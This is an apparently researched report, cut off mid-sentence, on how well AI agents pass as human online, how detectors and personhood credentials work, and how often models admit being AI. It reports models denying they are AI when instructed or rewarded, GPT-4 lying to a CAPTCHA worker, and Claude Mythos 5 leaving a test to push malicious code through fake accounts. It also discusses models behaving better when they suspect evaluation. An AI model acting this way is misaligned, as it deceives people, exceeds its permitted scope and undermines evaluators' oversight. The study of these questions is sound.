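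The study's own results support a milder conclusion. A classifier trained on fine-tuned GPT-4o's own tweets recognised 71.9% of the test tweets correctly, compared with 68.4% for one trained on tweets from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and 67.0% for one trained on tweets from a fine-tuned Llama model. A platform could therefore get most of the benefit by fine-tuning its own model and training a classifier on that model's tweets. It is uncertain how well this would work in practice, because all the fine-tuned models in the study had learned from the same collection of tweets, and a platform would not know which tweets an operator had used.

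### LLMs as judges

An LLM judge needs no examples, and the best ones do much better than people. On the pairs of Turing-test transcripts that Hager and colleagues used, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 76%, compared with 89% for GPTZero and 55% for the original interrogators.

Both LLM judges did far worse when the machine had a persona prompt. Against witnesses without one, including GPT-4o and ELIZA, Claude was right 96% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%. With the student persona, they fell to 59% and 58%. The published percentages imply about 271 persona games, which gives a margin of error of six points, so both judges probably still did slightly better than chance. The human interrogators were right in only 40% of those games, so the persona led them to the wrong answer more often than not. Replacing human panels with LLM judges to save money would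 therefore change the results.

Newer and larger models were generally better judges. GPT-3.5 scored 40%, GPT-4 48%, and GPT-5.1 between 63% and 68%. Extra reasoning time hardly helped Claude Opus 4.6, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with maximum reasoning time than with none.

The best judges had an advantage they might not have on a real platform. All the witness models were older than the judges, and Hager and colleagues point out that the judges may have seen text from those models during training. An operator can use a newly released model, and nobody has shown that LLM judges can recognise models of their own generation as well as they recognise older ones.

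### Seven chatbots that caught almost nobody

*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reported in October that seven chatbots identified AI participants in just three of 98 tests. The original appears to be a preprint, *When machines judge humanness*, which also has seven chatbot judges and three detections but counts 238 tests. The totals are probably compatible, since seven judges, seven AI participants and two kinds of prompt make 98 combinations, which would leave 140 tests with human participants. On that reading, the chatbots detected AI participants in 3% of the tests that included them.

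The judges included ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each asked one hidden participant up to ten questions of its own, then estimated the probability that the participant was human. The average estimate was 0.88 for AI participants and 0.78 for real people.

The format may well account for much of the gap between 3% and Claude Opus 4.6's 78%, because a judge who sees one participant at a time can answer "human" every time, which is impossible when choosing between two transcripts. But the format doesn't explain why the AI participants got the higher average. With averages like these, the seven chatbots would probably have picked the machine as the human more often than not if they had seen the participants in pairs.

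The age of the judging models seems to matter more. The seven chatbots were roughly as old as the models they questioned, and models of that age or older also judged poorly in other studies. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human readers transcripts of Turing tests. Overall, these judges scored below chance and were less accurate than the people who had conducted the tests. In the Turing Hotel's group chats, the AI participants who tried to identify the humans were right less than half the time, and they too were mostly small or older models.

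The chatbots' questions may also have contributed. They asked most often about emotions (14% of questions), memory (13%) and behaviour (11%), and usually explained their verdicts by how authentic the participant's personality and emotions seemed. Questions about human experiences had been among the least useful for human interrogators too. The judges in the experiment by Hager and colleagues read conversations in which people had already tried to expose the machine, so they did not have to think of questions. Finding out how much this matters would require letting a newer model ask the same participants its own questions.

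### Adding up the posts

An account usually leaves more evidence than one post or conversation, and weak evidence can add up. Suppose a detector gives every post a score, and AI posts score half a standard deviation higher than human ones on average, so that d′ is 0.5. Now add up the scores of n posts from one account. The gap between the AI total and the human total is n times as large as for one post. If the errors are independent, the spread of the totals grows only by the square root of n, because scores that are too high partly cancel scores that are too low. Dividing the gap by the spread gives

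d′ for n posts = √n × d′ for one post

Sixteen posts therefore have a d′ of √16 × 0.5, or 2. If half the accounts are human and half are AI, a detector that favors neither answer is right with probability Φ(d′/2). Its accuracy rises from about 60% with one post to 84% with sixteen.

Real posts are not independent, however. Even among human accounts, a high score on one post makes a high score on the next more likely. A person who writes formal English in one post will probably do so in the other fifteen, and a detector that misjudges the first for that reason will make the same mistake each time. An agent with a fixed persona also keeps the same manner from post to post, so if that manner leads the detector to classify one post as human, it will continue to do so. Most accounts also stick to a few subjects, so a detector that misjudges advice about tomato blight will misjudge many posts by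 a tomato enthusiast.

If the scores of any two posts from the same account have a correlation of ρ (rho), the formula becomes

d′ for n posts = d′ for one post × √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

The table compares independent posts with posts that have a correlation of 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Posts | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 69% | 65% |
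| 16 | 84% | 69% |
| 64 | 98% | 71% |

Accuracy approaches 100% as an account adds independent posts, but if the posts are modestly correlated (ρ = 0.2), it never exceeds about 71%, even after years of posting. This is because d′ can't exceed its value for one post divided by √ρ.

Accuracy across many posts also depends heavily on how well the detector does on a single post. The classifier that correctly labeled 71.6% of fine-tuned GPT-4o's tweets had a d′ of about 1.1 per tweet. With sixteen tweets and the same correlation, its accuracy would rise to about 87%. GPTZero's d′ on those tweets was approximately zero, so combining more of them would leave it near chance.

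Averaging scores also discards some evidence. Correlation between posts is a problem for a detector that scores each post separately, but software that examines the posts together can use their similarity as a clue. One such clue in the Reddit experiment was that many comments were similar in length.

Researchers already pool texts in this way on a small scale. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of persuasion by chatbots, tried to identify which of its 1,500 participants had used an LLM to write their answers. It combined each person's chat messages and a written explanation into one document and ran it through Pangram 4, an AI-text classifier, which flagged 92 people (6.1%). Nobody knows how many of the 92 had used AI. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of honest participants, almost 30 of them had not. The study used the flags only to check whether its results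 held up without those participants, so a wrong flag removed a little data from that check, whereas on a forum it could lead to someone losing their account.

### Profiles, routines and reports

Software that judges whole accounts can use much more than text. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined three sources. The first was the account's profile, including its name, biography, creation date, settings and follower count. The second was its behaviour, recorded as a string of letters with a different letter for original posts, reposts and replies. The researchers measured how far a standard compression program could shrink the string, since a repetitive routine shrinks more than a varied one. For the third, they ran two statistical detectors on every tweet and summarised the scores for the whole account, including the average, the spread and the share above a cut-off. A neural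 network combined the three sources into a verdict.

TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.5% of the accounts it was tested on in one collection and 97.5% in another. The first collection contained 1,140 accounts from the fox8 botnet and the same number of human accounts, and the second contained 1,906 simulated bots and 1,000 humans. For the fox8 collection, the published precision and recall imply that TRACE-Bot caught 225 of the 228 bots in the test set and wrongly flagged four of the 228 humans (1.8%).

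These scores are very high, but they depend mostly on the profiles. The researchers removed the sources of data in turn and measured the accuracy that remained.

| Data used | Fox8 botnet | Simulated bots |
|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Tweet scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Profile data alone did as well as the full system on one collection and better on the other. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that profiles are highly informative, but the results may instead reflect how the collections were built. The human accounts in the fox8 collection came from datasets assembled between about 2017 and 2019, while Yang and Menczer found the bots in 2023. A classifier given each account's creation date and follower count may have learned which dataset the account came from. In the other collection, the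 bots' profiles came from a simulation, which could have left recognizable patterns in them.

For each collection, TRACE-Bot was also trained on one part and tested on another. Its fox8 result therefore shows how well it can find the remaining members of a botnet when a platform has already identified most of them. This is useful because operators often reuse their methods, but the result gives little evidence of how well TRACE-Bot would detect an operator nobody has caught before.

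Automated detectors can do poorly on unfamiliar accounts, as La Gatta and colleagues found in an experiment with 80 bots on a private social platform. They tested several detectors, including two trained on older Twitter data and some LLM judges, and accuracy ranged from 39% to 56%. Some detectors labelled nearly every account a bot, so their detection rates were high but they had no practical value. The comparison with human judgement put the detectors at a disadvantage, because the bots had practised against one of them but never against people.

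The participants' reports were more accurate. The researchers gave more weight to reports from people with better records and counted an account as a bot if its weighted reports passed a threshold. This method found 41 of the 80 bots, and 67% of the accounts it flagged were bots. The paper reports an accuracy of 64.5%, which fits these figures only if the 86 active participants were the only humans included. In that case, the method wrongly flagged 20 of the 86, or 23%, and its d′ was about 0.8. Even that d′ may be too high, because the weights were based on how well people had judged the same accounts.

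Accounts with more reports were generally more likely to be bots. Of the accounts with one report, 47% were bots, compared with 63% of those with two and 86% of those with four, although only seven accounts had four. Of the accounts that nobody reported, 17% were bots, and these 38 bots made up almost half of all the bots. People got no better at finding bots over the five days.

People and software also tended to flag different accounts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two observers, with 0 meaning they agree no more often than chance and 1 meaning they always agree. Between the human group and each of the main detectors, it ranged from 0 to 0.09. La Gatta and colleagues see this as evidence that people and software use different clues and complement each other. That may be true, but two observers who were mostly guessing would also score near 0.

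After the researchers retrained the detectors on labelled accounts from the experiment, combining them with human reports worked better than using either alone. The best single detector reached an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the human reports. As with TRACE-Bot, the retrained detectors had learned from examples of the same bots. A platform facing a new campaign would not have such examples at first, so it would have to begin with its users' reports.

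### One million accounts

Even a good detector can make more wrong accusations than right ones when AI accounts are rare. On a platform with one million accounts, 1% of them AI, a detector that catches 90% of the AI accounts and wrongly accuses 2% of the human ones would make 9,000 right accusations and 19,800 wrong ones. Those rates are better than nearly all the results above.

The detector flags 9,000 of the 10,000 AI accounts and 2% of the 990,000 human accounts, or 19,800. Only 31% of the 28,800 flagged accounts are AI. If the platform banned them all, it would remove most of its covert agents and more than twice as many people.

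Even if TRACE-Bot performed as well on new operators' accounts as it did on fox8, it would still flag more people than AI accounts, about 17,400 compared with 9,900. A platform cannot assume it would perform that well. When Wang and colleagues trained the system on three bots for every human instead of equal numbers, its precision on fox8 fell to 83%. If they used the same test set, it wrongly flagged about 47 of the 228 people instead of four.

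For 95% of its flags to be correct at a detection rate of 90%, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 470 of the 990,000 people, or one in 2,100. Checking whether a detector is that accurate is also hard. To show with 95% confidence that its false-accusation rate is below one in 2,000, its developers would have to run it on about 6,000 accounts known to belong to people without wrongly flagging any. The fox8 test included 228 human accounts. The 6,000 people would also have to resemble the platform's members, including those who write in a second language or unusually formally.

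A platform can raise its cut-off so that the detector flags only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more AI accounts. It can also check every flagged account a second time. If the second check had the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes were independent, it would again flag 8,100 of the AI accounts but only 396 of the people, so 95% of the accounts still flagged would be AI. But a second text classifier would probably make many of the same mistakes, since formal English that triggers one may well trigger the other. The second check should therefore rely on different evidence, such as login times, reports from several members, or a request for proof that a person runs the account.

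## Keeping up an identity over time and across many accounts

To become a regular on the gardening forum, an AI agent has to open an account, write a hundred or more convincing replies, remember what it has said about itself, post at plausible hours, get on with other members, and cope when one of them asks if it is a bot. Researchers have tested agents on some of these tasks, mostly in sessions lasting minutes. No experiment seems to have followed unsupervised agents through all of them for months among real people. The Notre Dame bots ran for four days but couldn't remember earlier conversations. The Zurich experiment lasted four months, but a person approved every comment, and the accounts rarely commented twice in the same thread.

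### Opening an account

RepliBench comes closest to testing the first step. The UK government's AI Security Institute published this set of 20 tasks in 2025 to measure whether an AI could copy itself onto other computers without human help, and covers it in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. To do that, an AI would have to buy computing power, so some tasks involve an identity, such as passing the "know-your-customer" checks that financial services run on new customers. Across 11 of the tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

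Those averages cover many skills that have nothing to do with identity, and the report breaks them down only by broad area. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to keep access to the computers they had reached. The tasks are simplified, and the institute warns that a model that passes them might still fail in practice. The report gives no figure for how often real customers fail the same checks. The newest models it tested date from October 2025, so current ones probably do better.

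Opening accounts automatically may matter less for covert blending than it seems, because a person can open an account in a few minutes, or buy one, and hand it to an agent. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) describes brands buying old Reddit accounts, and upvotes at two cents each. Automation matters more to someone who wants thousands of accounts, and the 575,000 dormant accounts that Meta found suggest that at least one operator could already open them automatically.

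### A life story, a routine and friends

An agent posing as a member of an online community has to keep its life story consistent. If it mentions a childhood in Leeds in March, it shouldn't say in June that it grew up in Lyon. Agents can store notes about themselves, but nobody seems to have measured how often they contradict those notes over months, or how often anyone notices. People contradict themselves too, so such a study would also need to measure both for human members.

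A chat experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues, in which an AI imitated one of the researchers, provides a little evidence about timing. The AI took about 25 seconds to answer nearly every time. People's replies had a similar median, 26 seconds, but a mean of 35, because some took much longer. None of the participants who suspected an AI mentioned timing. But a forum's owner could compare a thousand response times and see how little they varied, which is harder for a chat partner who sees them one at a time. Whether agents can keep up a believable pattern of sleep, work and holidays is untested.

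The evidence on relationships is the thinnest. People trusted supportive agents in the team experiment by Yan and colleagues, but only over a single session. The Iranian accounts that Meta removed had tens of thousands of followers, but people can follow an account without knowing its owner.

### Fooling a man's friends

People who already know someone are harder to fool than strangers. Wellyanto and colleagues designed the Personal Imitation Game, in which an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two hidden players: the target, whom the interrogator knows, and an impersonator. The three discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the interrogator then tries to identify the target.

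The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three people who knew one another. They then built an AI version of the paper's lead author using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model. It could draw on 434,085 messages from about ten years of his chats, a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for two to 13 years, played without knowing an AI was involved.

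| Interrogator chose between | Result | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target and a friend imitating the target | Chose the target in 17 of 30 games | 57% | 39% to 73% |
| The AI and a friend, both imitating the author | Chose the AI in 7 of 10 games | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| The author and the AI | Chose the author in 13 of 20 games | 65% | 43% to 82% |

All three intervals include 50%, so these results are consistent with guessing. They are also consistent with friends recognising the real author four times out of five. In the human games, people could hardly tell one friend from another either, so an AI may do well in such a game because the game is hard for the judges.

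Two features of the design helped the AI. In the games against it, the author was answering two chats at once, which may have made him less like himself. The set topics were also meant to prevent the personal questions a suspicious friend would ask, such as what the interrogator had given the target for a birthday. In the all-human games, players who asked off-topic personal questions risked losing their prize.

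After the games, Wellyanto and colleagues asked the 20 participants whether any player might have been an AI, and six said yes (30%, with an interval from about 15% to 52%). The researchers base their claim that the system passed as human on the other 14. The question may have prompted some of the suspicion, and the researchers didn't ask it of people who had played only with humans, so there is no false-accusation rate to compare with the 30%.

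Friends who noticed something wrong mostly described an exaggerated version of the author. The AI used too many emojis, opened three messages in the same way, and said "let's gooooo" at the start of a conversation when the author would have saved it for the end. When one friend called it incompetent, it didn't push back. It seldom made things up, but it also rarely used the information it had. In one exchange, the author mentioned a trip to New Orleans that he and a friend had taken together, which helped the friend identify him. The AI saw the same exchange and didn't mention the trip.

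Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a particular person. AI imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. An agent with an invented identity has an easier task at first because everyone on the forum is a stranger. After a year, the regulars are acquaintances, and the agent's new posts have to resemble its earlier ones. That is probably easier than copying a real person, as long as the same model is writing. But developers withdraw old models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and a sudden change in a member's style could attract attention.

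### Pupils against their doubles

Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, had a group of American middle school pupils carry out the challenge step and let them ask anything. In their game, DoppelBot, three pupils chatted by text under code names with three AI doppelgängers, each posing as one of the pupils and copying that pupil's writing style. After each 100-second chat, everyone voted for a suspected AI. The bots ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

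On the first day, 79.3% of votes correctly went to an AI. Before the second day's game, pupils filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, and the researchers gave these to the bots. The bots' messages became measurably more like the pupils' own, yet accuracy rose to 86.7%.

The scores somewhat overstate how well the pupils could spot AIs. With three AIs among the other five players, someone voting at random in the first round would have been right 60% of the time. Each pupil could also easily spot the bot using their own name. The improvement is uncertain too, since a rise that large would occur by luck about one time in ten if practice made no difference. An analysis of 215 individual votes found clearer signs of learning, but pupils often agreed on whom to vote for, so the votes weren't independent.

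The change in tactics is more convincing. Messages that tested for things a bot couldn't know rose from 3.0% to 15.4% of the total, while random chatter fell from 37.7% to 9.0%. One pupil asked, "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" Another asked how many people were in the chat, because the AI would say six when only three were human. Pupils also organised themselves, for example by telling everyone not to answer questions.

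DoppelBot showed pupils who was human at the end of each game. Participants on La Gatta and colleagues' private platform never learned whether their reports were right, and they got no better in five days. Feedback may explain why only the pupils improved, though they were also looking for copies of people they knew, in a room they shared. Members of a gardening forum can't ask about the wall of a shared room, but they may be able to ask about a shared event, such as who brought the chutney to last summer's plant swap.

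### From one agent to a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues discuss thousands of accounts run by one operator. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, work across platforms, and need little human oversight. Their argument depends on four premises, some of which have stronger evidence than others.

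An agent can keep up an identity over time, since software can store a character and post around the clock. The commercial operation that Anthropic described in 2025 shows that a model can also manage accounts in practice. Any claim that readers will go on believing in such characters for months is a prediction.

The second premise is that the agents can coordinate without standing out. The Fox8 accounts coordinated, but they followed one another so regularly that researchers could identify the group. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to vary their timing and style enough to defeat detectors that look for such similarities, and eventually to imitate the patterns of real grassroots campaigns, but no public case demonstrates this.

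Next, the agents have to infiltrate communities. The Zurich accounts persuaded strangers with single comments, but being accepted as a member takes longer, and there is no good measurement of whether agents can do it.

The last premise is that many agents can create a false consensus. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes the danger as the illusion that "everyone is saying this". This can happen even if the statements are true. If ten accounts on the forum praise a fertiliser and one operator runs eight of them, a reader may count ten independent opinions when there are at most three. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people update their views more on what others seem to think than on evidence. That tendency is well supported, but nobody has measured how a swarm of LLM agents affects opinion on a real platform.

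The paper by Schroeder and colleagues calls its routes to harm "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms rank posts and make money. Another version of the paper makes a stronger claim, describing swarms that create an illusion of majority agreement "within days".

### Who would see it?

The best sceptical reply uses evidence that Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter around the 2016 US election, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Field experiments on online manipulation have found at most modest changes in attitude. On this view, influence is limited by how much attention the accounts get, which better writing doesn't increase.

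Schroeder and colleagues answer that human labour, blunt messages and slow revision limited the Russian operation, and that LLMs remove those limits. They add that the operation may have aimed to spread distrust as well as to change votes. The first answer is only partly convincing, because LLMs make posts easier to produce but the number of readers doesn't grow to match. In the operation OpenAI described in February 2026, whether a post drew views seemed to depend on how popular the account was.

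On present evidence, the sceptics seem right about national elections, but their argument is weaker for small communities. In a thread about whether a town should sell its allotments, four agents among twelve accounts can look like a third of local opinion without reaching a wide audience.

### Proving that a person is there

Some checks don't depend on writing style. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing which person. It relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break strong cryptography.

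Suppose a government office issues the credentials. It checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one, then puts a credential on the applicant's phone. When the holder joins the gardening forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that shows the credential is valid and reveals nothing else. It also sends a pseudonym that works only on that forum. One common way to produce it is

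pseudonym = F(secret in the credential, name of the service)

where F is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on the gardening forum, so the forum can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. A seed shop gets a different pseudonym and can't match the two.

Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that neither the issuer nor the services be able to trace or link a holder's activity, even if they work together. The limit applies to each issuer separately, so a forum that accepted credentials from five issuers might let one person open five accounts.

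The credential proves that a person obtained it, but not that the person writes the posts. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a dating app whose verified users let an AI chat for them. The app would still have to look for signs of AI use, such as activity at all hours. A credential does little to stop someone from running one covert agent, but it makes a swarm of them more expensive to run.

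The cost of keeping up many verified accounts depends on the price of an identity. In 2023, Gizmodo relayed reports that people in China were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. The data came from Worldcoin, a project that scans people's eyes to verify that they are unique humans. Worldcoin said the sellers were passing on verified "World IDs", not the scans themselves. At $30 each, 1,000 accounts would cost $30,000. If the platform banned half of them every month, replacing them would cost another $15,000 a month. Those costs might deter a company, but probably not a government.

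Making stolen credentials easy to cancel would reduce their value to thieves. But if people can cancel and replace credentials too easily, the issuer may lose track of who already has one. Someone who willingly sells a credential also has no reason to report it stolen.

### Privacy and exclusion

Payment for iris scans is also central to the privacy objection. Global Voices' *'I sold my iris; now what?'* (2025) reports that Brazilians received about $105 in cryptocurrency for a scan, and that at least 400,000 residents of São Paulo took part in about four months. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, sees such payments as part of a growing market for personal data, driven by demand from AI. If a scan is stolen, people can't change their iris as they would a password. Adler and colleagues point out that a credential could build on a driving licence or a tax number instead of biometrics.

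If people need official documents to get a credential proving they are human, those without documents are excluded. According to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, about 850 million people have no official identification, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity usable for online transactions. Refugees may find it especially hard to obtain or keep a credential. Governments that control the supply could deny credentials to dissidents, and readers might then dismiss the dissidents' posts as the work of bots. Adler and colleagues suggest using credentials for optional extras instead of basic access, which would exclude fewer people but leave room for unverified agents.

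Even a credential that protects anonymity perfectly might discourage people from speaking if they don't trust it. The issuer also needs watching, because it could secretly create credentials for people who don't exist. Schroeder and colleagues share several of these concerns and call proof of humanity "no panacea", but they still consider stronger checks on where content comes from among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously and repeating the check from time to time in case someone has hijacked the account.

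### What platforms introduced in 2026

Reddit announced its policy on 25 March 2026 in "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). The policy introduced labels for permitted bots and checks for accounts that behave like automated ones. According to Engadget, Reddit expects these checks to be rare and may restrict accounts that fail. The first checks used Face ID and passkeys (login keys that a user unlocks on a phone or computer), and Reddit was considering World ID. In Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, Huffman promises that no system will reveal users' real identities to Reddit or their Reddit activity to an outside company. In November, Novaknown still described Reddit as asking for proof only from accounts it already suspected.

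Reddit's first methods are weaker than a personhood credential. A face scan or passkey shows that someone can unlock a particular device, which is reasonable evidence that a person is present at that moment. It doesn't show whether the person has other accounts or who will write the next post.

Worldcoin has since shortened its name to World and has been moving its World ID scheme towards business customers. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that the company behind it plans to charge apps for verifying users and to shrink its presence in most of its markets, after announcing layoffs. One new use is ticket sales. For the singer Ricardo Arjona's November concerts in Guatemala, organisers sold reserved tickets only to people with a World ID, according to Biometric Update's *World ID keeps concert tickets from scalpers and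 bots as Credentials expand*. Tickets suit this check because the seller mainly needs to limit how many each person buys, whereas a forum's operators also need to know who is writing the posts.

Checking only suspicious accounts spares most members from having to prove they are human, and it can correct many of a detector's mistakes. On the earlier platform with one million accounts, a detector flagged 9,000 AI accounts and 19,800 people. If the platform asked all of them for proof and 5% of the people couldn't or wouldn't give it, 990 people would lose their accounts instead of 19,800. But if operators completed the check for half of the AI accounts, 4,500 of those would stay, and the platform would record them as human.

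## Whether models say they are AI, and the rules that require it

A member of the gardening forum who suspects that an AI runs an account can ask it. The answer depends partly on how the developer trained the model and partly on what the operator has told it to say.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability here means how well a model can pass as human when told to, which the Turing tests with persona prompts measured. Propensity is how often a model hides that it is AI when nobody has told it to. Safeguards are whatever stops customers from making a released product pose as human, such as training the model to refuse or a filter that checks its replies.

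*RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how often models admit to being AI when someone asks. With no other instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 admitted it close to 90% of the time. Adding one sentence that told it never to do so reduced the figure to below 5%. Opus 4.6 therefore usually doesn't hide that it is an AI by default, but its training did not prevent it from doing so when instructed.

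*RealityTest* had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people would believe a model that denies being AI. The Turing tests had human judges but used other models. GPT-5 with a persona prompt won 59% of its 15-minute games, while the closely related GPT-5.1 admitted to being AI in 86% of its *RealityTest* replies. GPT-4o, by contrast, won only about 22% of its five-minute games without a persona prompt, yet admitted to being AI just 13% of the time.

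A model's low propensity to pose as human gives no protection against an operator who wants to deceive people, because the operator writes the model's instructions. Propensity matters more when a company gives its support bot a human name without thinking about disclosure, or when an agent chooses its own methods.

### Asking the model

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether they were AI, using 20 versions of the question. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek's V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Hume's EVI. Before each question, the model received one of 35 opening instructions. The researchers ran every combination of question and instruction ten times, which gave 7,000 replies per model. An LLM grader sorted the replies into admissions, evasions and claims to be human, and only clear admissions counted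 as disclosure. The grader agreed with human graders on 99% of a sample of 200 replies.

*RealityTest* later tried the same four levels of instruction on the three text models and three speech models that had disclosed most often. The table shows how often models disclosed in each study.

| Instruction | Gausen and colleagues, six text models | *RealityTest*, best text and speech models |
|---|---|---|
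| No character | Almost 100% for most | 75–91% |
| Play a character | Under 50% for most | 52–78% |
| Stay in character | Lower still | Lower still |
| Never admit to being AI | Below 1.5% for all | 3–27% |

The drop in the second row matters most for ordinary users, because those instructions contained nothing about concealment and could be as short as a name, an age and a sex. A 200-word description of the character generally lowered disclosure further.

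Gausen and colleagues also added an instruction for GPT-4o and EVI to always disclose that they were AI when asked. When other instructions forbade disclosure, the models disclosed less than 25% of the time, and often not at all.

Professional roles have a similar effect. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) describes an audit in which 16 open-weight models answered questions about their knowledge and expertise. They acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of replies under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2% when given a professional role. The 36.2% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table, because failing to mention being AI when asked about expertise is a milder fault than denying it.

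Researchers wrote the questions in both of these studies. For *RealityTest*, 784 people from 49 countries read descriptions of conversations and typed or spoke what they would say to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of their 3,152 responses asked directly. Another 18% asked about the other party's life, 11% set a task such as joining a video call, and 3% tried to exploit a known weakness of AI systems. The remaining 37% contained no explicit test. These people were told to find out, so an unsuspecting forum member would presumably ask even less often.

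The researchers then scored 17 text models on the direct questions, with each model playing a role. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed most often, at 92%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 86%. Opus 4.6 disclosed 66% of the time, and the lowest model only 8%. Google's models were among the lowest. The six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. (The ranges in the table probably run from the speech average to the text average, since Haiku 4.5 alone exceeded 78% with a role.)

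The wording of the question explained 26% of the variation among text replies, while the choice of model explained 18%. A test with only a few stock questions could therefore rank models wrongly. Models disclosed less in conversations set up like scams than in customer service, even though no instruction mentioned disclosure. People were least likely to ask directly in the deceptive scenarios. The researchers suggest that people in dating chats may be afraid of offending a real match.

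Including up to 20 earlier turns of conversation had no consistent effect on whether models said they were AI, but this is weak evidence about accounts that have been posting for months.

How much the forum member can learn by asking depends on how often agents admit to being AI. Suppose the member thinks that the account is equally likely to belong to a person or an agent, and that no person would claim to be AI. An admission then shows that the account belongs to an agent. If agents admit it 66% of the time, a reply without an admission lowers the probability that the account belongs to an agent from 50% to 25%. If the operator has told the agent never to admit it and the rate is 5%, the same reply lowers the probability only to 49%.

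### Pretending without being told

The models in the studies above had little to gain by claiming to be human. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* tested eight leading models as agents with a task to complete. All eight hid that they were AI when the operator told them to. Without that instruction, seven still claimed to be human when the task rewarded it. A model that is honest about being AI in a plain chat may therefore be less honest when it has a goal.

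The best-known early example dates from 2023. In tests before its release, GPT-4, with help from researchers, hired an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it was not and that a vision impairment made the images hard to see, according to the blog post *No, AI Does Not Lie*. GPT-4 apparently had no instruction to lie, but a single conversation can't show how often it would have done the same.

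A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when AISI was testing whether models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the agents acted on the live internet instead. In its technical report, which Willison quotes, AISI counted 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two challenges. Some of these instances targeted real people and organisations.

AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The attack failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

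The test conditions were unusually permissive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and that the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models were off. A configuration error also left the tasks with no apparent solution, which AISI thought had pushed the models towards more extreme methods. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed instructions to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access to something).

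The incident is therefore evidence of what Mythos 5 was inclined to do under pressure, not of what a released product would allow. Anthropic counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. This count covers every kind of unsanctioned action, so it is not the rate at which the model posed as other people. The incident is also weak evidence of the model's ability to pass as human, because a maintainer can reject bad code without suspecting that an AI wrote it, or can suspect an AI and still judge the code on its merits.

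*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling it the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make attacks less frequent. Models from other developers showed similar but less prominent problems.

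### When a model suspects a test

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the lower attack rate.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will underestimate how likely it is to deceive. Models now suspect tests very often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

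Suppose a model claims to be human in 2% of the conversations that it suspects are tests and in 30% of the others. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, evaluators will measure

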